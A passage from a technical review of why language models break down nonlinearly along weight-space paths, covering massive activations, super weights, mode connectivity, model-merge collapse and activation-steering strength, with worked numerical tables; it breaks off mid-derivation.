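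These cases suggest that the order in which the failures appear depends on which margin is narrowest in a particular model and direction. Researchers could test this by giving models along the path the same finished answers and recording the logits of the stop token, the highest-scoring alternative and the main special tokens at the point where the answer should end. They could also record where the solution is complete, where the first special token leaks and where the first repeated line begins in answers the models write themselves. If the hypothesis is right, the margins on the finished answers should predict which failure appears first as α grows.

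## Where the nonlinearity arises inside the network

The accelerating loss in Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2 model showed that the network responds nonlinearly to weight changes. As the weights move along a straight line, the network multiplies many of them together and passes the results through nonlinear functions, so its outputs follow a curve.

### Inside one layer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates this state twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out both blocks for the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. Each block computes

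new h = h + F(norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state, F is the block and norm rescales h to a fixed length. The first term, which carries the old state forward unchanged, is the residual connection.

The attention block scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. If x and y are the normalized states of the two tokens, the score on a linear path is proportional to

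(W_Q + αD_Q)x · (W_K + αD_K)y,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and D_Q and D_K are the parts of δ that change them. Multiplying this out gives a constant, a term in α and a term in α². The α² term disappears if only one of the matrices moves, for example because LoRA adapts the queries but not the keys.

Softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens, A and B, and A's lead in score is 4 − α − α²:

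| α | A's lead | Attention on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | −8 | 0.03% |

The share of attention on A falls from 90% to 10% over 1.1 units of α. Without the α² term, this would take 4.4 units. Softmax also saturates, so if A's lead were 10, it could shrink to 7 and A would still get more than 99.9% of the attention. The block then applies two more matrices to the attended tokens, which adds another product of weights that change with α.

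The feed-forward block computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)),

where h is now the normalized state, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For example, it maps 5 to 4.97 and −5 to −0.03. Where the gate entry is large and positive, the contribution is a product of three moving quantities, so it is roughly cubic in α. If all three grow by 10%, the contribution grows by 33%. Where the gate entry is strongly negative, the contribution stays near zero whatever the other two matrices do.

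These formulas assume that the block's input is fixed, which is true only at the start of the network. Every later block receives a state that already depends on α.

### Multiplying through 32 layers

A toy chain shows how quickly such dependence can build up. Take 32 layers that each multiply their input by 1 + 0.1α. The whole chain multiplies it by (1 + 0.1α)³², while a first-order estimate, which adds up the separate effects of the layers, gives 1 + 3.2α:

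| α | Actual factor | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 342 | 7.4 |

At α = 1, the factor has increased by 20.1. Only 3.2 of this comes from layers acting separately. Interactions between two layers add about 5, interactions among three layers add another 5, and interactions among larger groups account for the rest.

The chain grows quickly but without a sudden jump, because its logarithm rises almost linearly. A sudden failure would require a later step that responds only once the signal is large enough, such as a softmax or the choice of the top token.

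Real models also don't multiply scale in this way. Suppose a path makes the token embeddings (the initial hidden states) and the output of every block 10% larger. Every hidden state is then 10% longer, but each normalization removes the difference, including the last one before the logits. The model's predictions stay practically the same, whereas the toy chain would amplify its signal 21-fold.

Fan and colleagues' looped model with its gains scaled up by 10% is a less idealized example. The model runs through its 24 layers four times, which applies 96 factors of 1.1. In a plain chain, these would multiply the signal by about 9,400, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose.

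Residual connections weaken interactions between layers because each block adds to the state instead of replacing it, so a change in one block affects only part of the sum. Normalization removes changes in the state's length but not in its direction. If a change in one block's weights turns the state slightly, all later blocks receive the turned state, and their own weights have changed too. Layers can therefore still interact, although much more weakly than in the toy chain.

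### Separating the layers from the activation functions

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) found an exact way to separate the nonlinearity that comes from multiplying weights in different layers from the nonlinearity that comes from activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside the network. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

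They compare the real network with a "frozen" copy, in which a straight line replaces each activation function. The line is the function's tangent at the value it receives in the original network. The change in output is then the sum of three parts:

- the first-order response, which is proportional to α
- the cross-layer polynomial, which contains the higher powers of α that the frozen copy produces
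- the activation-transition term, which is the difference between the real network and the frozen copy

Consider a tiny network with output v × ReLU(w), where both weights start at 1. Along the path w = 1 − α and v = 1 + α, the frozen copy gives (1 + α)(1 − α) = 1 − α². The real network agrees until α = 1, where the ReLU switches off:

| α | Output | First-order response | Cross-layer polynomial | Activation transition |
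|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | +3 |

The first-order response is zero throughout, so the initial slope does not indicate that the output will vanish. The two nonlinear parts can also partly cancel, as they do at α = 2.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured the three parts in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks with no attention, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They moved the weights in 256 directions by about 1% of each layer's size. The cross-layer polynomial dominated the nonlinear response throughout training. In networks with ReLU or a close variant of it, its lead over the activation-transition term grew substantially between the start and end of training.

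They then looked for directions that don't change the frozen copy's output. Along these directions, only the activation-transition term can change the network's output, so the weights should be able to move far before it changes. In an MLP with 64 units per layer, the median distance before the output changed visibly was about 300 times that for generic directions. They call these regions flat oceans. Chen and colleagues found their basins with random noise, whereas flat oceans come from directions that the researchers constructed to have no effect on the frozen copy.

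Wider networks had more of these directions. In the second hidden layer, they made up 6.7% of the dimensions at a width of 32 and 87.9% at a width of 256. If 87.9% of the dimensions have no effect, a random step in that layer has roughly the same effect as a step 0.35 times as long in the remaining dimensions, since √0.121 ≈ 0.35. This might help explain why larger language models tolerate more noise. Depth had the opposite effect from width, and with five hidden layers, the second layer had none of these directions left at the end of training.

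A single unit switching on or off usually had little effect. In three runs, the first unit switched after a move of 0.03 to 0.3, but the output changed visibly only at about 3. Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained other networks with a penalty that kept units away from their switching points. The penalty delayed the first switch, but in five of six runs the output still changed visibly at the same point. A cliff in such a network would therefore need many switches, or a few especially influential ones.

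The experiments covered MLPs, convolutional networks, versions with batch normalization, and the last layers of two large image models, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, but no language models. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, but the researchers edited only its final feed-forward block and output layer, and left attention and residual blocks for future work. In ViT-B/16, along directions chosen to have little effect, activation changes were the larger source of nonlinearity near the point of visible change. The balance between the two sources therefore depends on the architecture and direction.

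The size of the step also matters. If a language model's weights are typically around 0.02, the noise of 0.005 that roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's coding score is 25% of a typical weight, far more than the 1% in the MLP comparison. Dufour and colleagues' linear approximation was largely inaccurate at such distances in a language model, but their result doesn't show which of the two nonlinear parts dominates. Separating the two parts in the same way would require tangents for softmax and normalization too, since both combine many numbers.

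### A few enormous activations

Some of the values inside a language model matter far more than others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes hidden states in which a handful of numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest. A number counts as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the 40,000 numbers in the paper's example were massive, always in the same two channels (positions in the hidden state) and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

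Setting these four massive activations to zero at one layer made the model's perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average values also did no harm, so the model needs them as constants and not as information about the text. They also attract much of the attention from later tokens.

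Single weights can be just as critical. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, then compared this with removing 7,000 other very large weights:

| Change | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |

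The super weight is in the W_down matrix of an early layer, where it helps create a massive activation. Removing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%. Restoring the activation recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Removing it also shifts probability toward common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model normally predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

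Later work explains how one block can create such large numbers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier for one input direction, because the gate and up matrices respond to the same input and the block multiplies their results. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single input channel. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, this channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 at the other tokens. Random inputs also produced massive activations when their largest value was in this channel, but not when it was in either of two other channels.

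Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the gate's SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens, but Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models. In both accounts, the massive activation grows quadratically with the trigger. The three matrices can also change along a linear path. If the trigger and the three relevant weights all grow by 10%, the massive activation grows by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 61%.

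Normalization can hide such changes for a long time. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose the other 4,094 numbers in that token's state have a typical size of 0.4, and a path shrinks both massive activations together. Their share of the normalized state's length would then be:

| Reduction in both massive activations | Share of the normalized length |
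|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 12% |

If the activations shrink in proportion to α, the constant signal barely changes for the first nine tenths of the way, then vanishes over a short distance. In this calculation, the sudden drop occurs inside the network, before any token choice or scoring.

The plateau depends on the ratio between the two activations staying the same. If only the larger one shrinks by 75%, the normalized state turns by about 37 degrees. This could explain why losing one super weight does so much damage even though the activation it feeds remains large. However, the 75% figure comes from Llama-7B, while the activation sizes come from LLaMA2-7B.

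### Massive activations and region changes

A further effect of massive activations concerns the points at which units switch on or off. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and follows a different linear formula in each. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations push hidden states away from the boundaries between regions. To test this, they set the largest activations to zero and counted how many boundaries passed close to each input:

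| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 11.7 |
| Same | 4 largest | 26.0% | 43.1 |
| Same | 4 random | 63.7% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 2,483 |
| Same | 6 largest | 21.1% | 3,256 |
| Same | 6 random | 40.6% | 2,518 |

Without the massive activations, small changes to the token embeddings also altered the models' predictions more often.

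Massive activations can protect a model against changes to its inputs without protecting it against changes to its weights. If a unit reads a massive activation of 1,000 through a weight of 0.01, this contributes 10 to the unit's value and puts it far from its switching point at zero. Changing another input by 1, through an equally small weight, shifts the value by only 0.01. But lowering the weight on the massive activation by 0.01 removes the entire 10, because the activation multiplies any change in its weight by 1,000. This example leaves out normalization, as does the theory in the paper. Fahradyan and colleagues tested changes to inputs, not weights.

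### Does disturbing these values cause earlier failure?

Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3, which traces a straight line in weight space where δ is zero for every other weight. Accuracy collapsed at a factor of 0, while some factors above 1 improved it slightly.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, come closer to a comparison at equal distance. They trained OLMo-1B on science questions while updating only 4,096 weights at a time. The model started at 60.7% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing.

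| Weights trained | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The 4,096 largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the W_down matrices | 64.2% |

With about 420 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, each weight should move by at most about 0.04, so neither change should be much longer than 2.7. One change left the model guessing, and the other improved it. This is the best available evidence that disturbing the largest weights causes earlier failure. But training doesn't follow a straight line, the two changes may differ in actual length, and most of the 4,096 largest weights are probably not critical on their own.

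Weight size is also a poor way to find critical weights. Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five models by removing known super weights, which raised OLMo-1B's perplexity 3,663-fold. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect.

If a super weight is around 1, random noise with σ = 0.005 changes it by only about half a percent. The noise could do more damage through the other weights in the same column of W_down, since Mao and colleagues found that the massive output in Llama-3.2-1B is almost parallel to one such column. Across the column's 2,048 entries, the noise has a length of about 0.23, which would turn a column of length 1 by about 13 degrees. This angle grows gradually with σ, so it would cause a sudden failure only if later layers responded abruptly once it passed some threshold.

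No published study seems to have followed massive activations along a random, worst-case or fine-tuning direction up to the onset. To help settle their role, researchers could reset the massive activations to their original values at each α and measure the onset again. If the onset moves to a much larger α, damage to these activations is a major cause of the cliff, but if it stays in place, the cause lies elsewhere. Researchers could also set δ to zero at the known super weights and see whether worst-case directions become less harmful.

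Where the nonlinearity arises probably differs between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing massive activations badly harms LLaMA-2-7B, moderately harms Falcon-7B and doesn't seem to harm Falcon-2-11B. By changing the normalization design, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that predicted text just as well without massive activations. A model may therefore depend on these activations because of how it was trained, rather than because all language models need them.

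In at least one model, these weights also affect when an answer ends. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel set its candidate super weights to zero. Its end-of-message token became 16% more likely, and at ordinary sampling settings the model often produced it immediately. At a much higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, the model kept writing but soon began repeating single words and symbols.

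## Lines between trained models: what mode connectivity does and does not guarantee

Although networks respond nonlinearly to changes in their weights, many straight lines between two trained models pass only through models that work. This property, called linear mode connectivity, is often used to explain why merging models succeeds. It guarantees less than people often assume, especially about the answers models write and about points on the line beyond the two trained models.

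### The loss barrier

Take two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and mix them as (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B. With L for the loss, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier:

barrier = the maximum, for λ from 0 to 1, of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)]

The part in square brackets is the straight-line average of the two models' losses. Here is an invented example:

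| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the mixture | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Straight-line average | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.5. Some papers, including *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026), instead subtract the mean of the two losses, here 2.2, which would give a barrier of 0.6. The definitions agree when both models have the same loss. If the loss rose in a straight line from 2.0 to 2.4, the first definition would give a barrier of zero, even though every mixture would be worse than model A.

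### From curved paths to straight ones

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov each found that curves of nearly constant loss connect image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The straight lines between those classifiers did not have low loss.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when a straight line can connect two trained networks without a large rise in error. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They counted the copies as connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points on the line between them.

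When the copies split at the very start, only the smallest network passed this test. For the others, some mixtures did no better than guessing. But ResNet-20 passed once its copies shared the first 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 once they shared about 20%. Copies that split later also spend less time training apart, which alone could explain the result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of two networks a full training run after the split, and the barriers barely changed.

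Networks that share no training can fail to connect simply because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first unit detects edges and its second detects colors, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging the weights gives two units that each detect a bit of both. In 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa removed the barrier by reordering one network's units to match the other's. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that this worked only with one type of normalization and in networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that widening the networks is enough without any reordering.

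Rescaling can create a barrier too. In the network v × ReLU(w), multiplying w by 100 and dividing v by 100 doesn't change the output. But at the midpoint between w = 1, v = 1 and w = 100, v = 0.01, the output is 25.5 instead of 1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that barriers can grow without limit in networks with activation functions of this kind. It suggests that low barriers are common in practice because training reaches only a small part of the possible solutions.

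Transformers allow many more changes that preserve their output, such as rotating the whole hidden state or swapping attention heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used these symmetries to lower barriers between separately trained transformers. Li and Shen extended the approach to pre-trained language models. They measured these barriers on Wikipedia text between separately trained Pythia models:

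| Alignment before mixing | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Match similar weights | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Train the alignment to lower the loss on the line | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity by about 100, and one of 0.23 multiplies it by 1.26. Matching similar weights barely lowers the barrier, and for the two larger models it slightly raises it. The trained alignment also works for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, but leaves a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B, so size isn't the only factor.

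Distance does not create these barriers. Kiss and colleagues moved image networks in random directions, as far as the distance to another trained network, and accuracy hardly changed. When they went five times as far, accuracy stayed nearly constant for a short stretch and then dropped sharply, much as language model scores do under random noise. In the widest networks tested this way, moving toward an aligned trained network first raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the way along, and then lowered it toward the middle.

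### Why fine-tuned models usually connect

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share most of their training, like the copies that Frankle and colleagues split late. They are also often close together in weight space. For example, the Alpaca task vector for Qwen2.5-7B is short.

Being close helps because the loss is convex in the logits. The loss on a token is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit. Convexity means that along a straight line in the logits, the loss never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. If the logits changed linearly with λ, there could be no barrier. A barrier requires a nonlinear response, and Dufour and colleagues found that a language model responds almost linearly to small random weight changes but not to large ones.

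Models adapted in quite different ways can still be connected. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) adapted BERT, an early language model, once by ordinary fine-tuning and once by only switching off some of its weights. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two resulting models.

However, starting from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee connection. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT classifiers fine-tuned on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some classifiers relied on shared words, so they wrongly accepted "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Others took sentence structure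 into account. Classifiers with the same strategy were well connected to each other, but the lines between the two groups had large barriers.

Longer training didn't generally bring the groups together. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, some classifiers near the edge of the word-matching group drifted toward the other group, while those near the center became more firmly separated from the other group. Fine-tuning a chat model doesn't usually add a new, randomly initialized output layer, so such splits may be rarer among chat models.

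### The plateau between random and trained weights

Researchers also study the line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. In deep networks, accuracy often stays at the level of guessing for most of the line and rises only near the trained end. In these cases, accuracy drops suddenly when the weights move from their trained values back toward their starting values.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, explain it by the biases, the constants that a network adds to its results. If the starting weights are small, the mixture at coefficient α has roughly α times the trained weights. The part of the output that depends on the input passes through r layers, so it scales as α^r. The last layer's bias scales only as α:

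output ≈ α^r × signal + α × bias

Suppose that in the trained network, the signal favors the correct class by 10 and the bias favors a wrong class by 1. The correct class wins once 10α^r is larger than α:

| Layers, r | α at which the correct class starts to win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.86 |

Before that point, the biases determine the output, so the network puts every input in the same class. The biases differ between classes even when the training data contain the same number of examples of each. In a simplified model of training, the bias for a class starts to fall once the network has learned that class, so the class it learns last ends up with the largest bias.

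Wang and colleagues' tests on image networks support this account. Networks trained without biases had a much shorter accuracy plateau or none. Scaling the biases in the same way as the signal also shortened the plateau.

This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a line from a pre-trained to a tuned language model. The pre-trained weights are far from zero, so the signal doesn't start near zero, and the output layers of Llama and Qwen2.5 have no biases. Gemma-3-12B's IFEval and MATH scores don't show such a plateau, since both have risen a lot by the halfway point.

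A similar effect is still possible for a single behavior that depends on changes in several layers at once. Its signal could grow as a higher power of α and at first be weaker than a competing signal that grows in proportion to α. This might explain why the closing marker in Wu and colleagues' mixtures of Qwen3-4B models is almost absent for the first 40% of the path.

### What a low barrier leaves open

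A low barrier means that loss rises little on the line segment between two models, but it doesn't limit how high the loss can go beyond them. For example, Gemma-3-12B changes gradually along the line to its instruction-tuned version, but its MATH score collapses when the line is extended past that version.

The barrier is also an average over tokens, so it can stay small even when the model fails at the one token that ends an answer. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has one natural place to stop, and the probability of stopping there falls from nearly 100% to 0.7%. The loss on that token rises by about 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.005. Li and Shen describe a barrier of 0.18, 36 times as large, as near zero. A test on Wikipedia text also doesn't measure how well a model ends a chat turn.

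A mixture can even choose a token that neither of the original models would choose, although there is no barrier. Suppose the logits respond perfectly linearly:

| Model | Logit of X | Logit of Y | Logit of Z | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | X |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Midpoint | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Z |

If X is correct, the loss is 0.35 for A, 3.35 for B and 1.29 for the midpoint, well below the average of 1.85. The result is the same if Y is correct. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on linear mode connectivity to argue that mixtures of Instruct and Thinking models are well behaved. But the mixture that printed a tool-call marker where it should have ended its reasoning may have made this kind of error.

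Models on a low-loss line may also differ in how much further change they tolerate. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment and measured curvature, or how fast the slope of the loss changes. For copies that split late, curvature varied more along the line than the loss did.

### Merges of heavily trained models

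Models that share a base model may still merge badly if they have trained for long. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of specialist models. They shortened the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest, averaged all of them, multiplied the average by a coefficient c, and added the result to the base model. For two specialists, c was 0.5, which put the merged model halfway between the base model and the average of the shortened specialists.

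Seven merges collapsed, and the other 15 scored within about a point of the base model or better. These are some of the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Merge | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math and Coder | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Coder and Coder-Instruct | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: Japanese and biomedical, after further training | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math, Coder and Instruct | 68.0 | 68.6 |
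| Llama-3.1-8B: two differently trained chat and reasoning models | 59.3 | 62.6 |

The table has only one value of c for each merge, so the absence of intermediate results isn't evidence of a cliff along a line. For Math and Coder, the average score falls from 68.0 at c = 0 to 49.5 at c = 0.5 and 28.8 at c = 1, roughly the level of guessing. Three points are too few to show whether the score stays level before it falls.

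Some of the harmless merges probably contain very little of their specialists. Based on the distances Chen and colleagues measured, shortening the math task vector to the length of the Instruct vector would leave only about 1.4% of it, which would explain why a model merged this way still performs like the base model.

The collapse of the merge between the two coding models is more surprising, because one is a chat version of the other. Their task vectors hardly differ, so the merged model lies near the midpoint of the line from the base model to Coder. *Task Vector Descent* found worse scores in the middle of that line. Good connectivity between the two coding models wouldn't prevent this failure, because the merged model isn't on the segment between them.

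Lee and colleagues directly tested how training affects merging, using the Japanese and biomedical pair. After a billion tokens of training for each specialist, the merge was harmless. They then trained both specialists for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each specialist got better at predicting text in its own domain, but the merge now scored 20.3 points below the base model. Because the learning rate and the amount of training both increased, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

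Their repair method brings this merge and four other collapsed ones back to about the base model's level by discarding most of the change. For Math and Coder, it keeps an update only 2.2% as long as the plain average. The repaired model solves 30.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 53.6% for the math specialist, so it has lost much of the skill the merge should have preserved.

### Conflicting tasks and reasoning models

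Merging can also fail when the specialists had only ordinary fine-tuning. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on eight language tasks and averaged the eight models. These are the accuracies on four of the tasks:

| Task | Specialist | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a review positive? | 96.0% | 94.5% |
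| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI: does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | 78.9% | 19.7% |

All five merging methods tested gave exactly 63.2% on QQP, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer for every question pair. One of the methods, DARE, which deletes random entries of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate, scored 0% on SST-2. Always giving the same valid answer would get some reviews right, so the DARE model probably produced no valid answers.

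The task affected the damage from merging far more than the merging method did. Among merged pairs of Qwen2.5-3B specialists, the damage correlated significantly with the distance between the specialists' hidden states for every method except DARE, but not with any of four measures of conflict between their weight changes.

Cao and colleagues also prove that if two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's hidden states are at least Δ/2 away from one of them. This follows from basic geometry, but it doesn't imply that such a distance ruins the answers. They also claim that averaging can keep the merged model's hidden states fairly close to those of all the specialists, but this assumes that hidden states change linearly as the weights are mixed. Linear mode connectivity doesn't imply that assumption, since it only concerns the loss.

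In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) merge reasoning models with base models to shorten their answers. Ordinary merging cuts answer length by nearly half but lowers accuracy by about 10%, a loss they attribute partly to unusually large activations. They count any activation more than five times the mean as an outlier, a much looser standard than for massive activations. On the same input, the reasoning model produces larger outliers than the base model, and they argue that mixing the weights makes these patterns interfere.

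Two experiments tested this. Dividing the reasoning model's weights by a number slightly above 1 before merging improved the result. Reducing the reasoning model's share in layers with many outliers lowered accuracy by 40%, but the same change in layers with few outliers had little effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of outliers, because dividing the weights also reduces the reasoning model's share of the mixture, and the layers with many outliers are at the beginning and end of the network, where changes might do more harm for other reasons. Still, a merging method based on these findings shortened answers by 55% on average and was 2.4 to 5.7% more accurate than existing methods.

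Many merges of public models neither collapse nor help much. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merged up to 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. Of the six merging methods they tested, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably improved on the base model, and its gains were limited. Their formula for task arithmetic adds the task vectors at full strength instead of averaging them. The merged model therefore generally lies outside the region between the fine-tuned models, so linear mode connectivity can't explain why the method works.

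A model's performance can also fall while its hidden states still contain useful information. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its math and coding versions. The merged models mostly scored between the two originals but did worse on hard math problems. However, simple classifiers could often extract more information about grammar from the merged models' hidden states than from those of the originals.

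The benchmarks in Hitit and colleagues' study are multiple-choice tests run without a chat template. A merged model could do well on all of them and still be unable to end a chat answer.

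## Activation steering and why it breaks down at high strength

Activation steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength α, to a model's hidden states and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Moderate strengths can make answers more cheerful or more cautious, but high strengths ruin the text, much as long moves through weight space do. Steering is easier to analyze than most weight changes because it often acts at only one layer, and researchers have partly worked out mathematically how its effects depend on strength.

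### Steering as a change to a bias

For a linear layer with input h, weight matrix W and bias b, adding a steering vector v with strength α gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv).

The right-hand side is the same layer with a different bias, so increasing the strength traces a linear path in weight space. On this path, δ equals v for this bias and zero for every other weight. Many layers in models such as Llama have no bias, but adding a bias of zero doesn't change the model. The path then runs through a slightly larger weight space.

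Researchers usually steer the residual stream, the running hidden state that each block adds to. Adding the steering vector v after a block has the same effect as adding v to the bias of the block's last matrix, but only if the software adds v at every token position, because a bias applies at all of them. Steering only the last token of a prompt doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the weights.

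The analogy with other weight changes is limited, because a steering vector shifts every input by the same amount. Take a layer that computes 2h + 1. Steering adds 3α to its output, while a weight change turns the 2 into 2 + α. At α = 2:

| Input h | Original output | After steering | After the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| −2 | −3 | 3 | −7 |

Steering raises every output by 6, while the weight change raises some outputs and lowers others. In a real layer, the shift αΔWh can also point in a different direction for each input. A rank-one LoRA update falls between the two because it always shifts the output along the same line, but the size and sign of the shift depend on the input.

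Steering at one layer also avoids multiplying changed weights together, which happens when a task vector alters every layer. For a fixed text, the steered state moves in an exactly straight line as steering strength increases, and later layers keep their original weights, so any sudden change must come from how those layers respond or from decoding.

### How token probabilities change with strength

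*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of a common kind of steering vector in a simplified model. The vector is the average hidden state over texts that express a concept, such as joy, minus the average over texts that don't.

In the simplified model, the vocabulary splits into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one of them. Every token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. The model gives each context a hidden state, multiplies it by a single matrix to get the logits, and reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

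Since the logits depend linearly on the hidden state, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the contexts that express the concept, minus its average after the other contexts used to build the vector. The steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Here is an invented example for steering toward joy:

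| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 1% | 15% | 54% | 80% | 97% |
| happy | 2 | 5% | 28% | 37% | 20% | 3% |
| the | 0 | 64% | 48% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| sad | −1 | 30% | 8% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Both joy tokens | | 6% | 43% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability peaks near α = 1.7 and then falls. The proof looks at the rate at which a token's probability changes, which is

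p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M),

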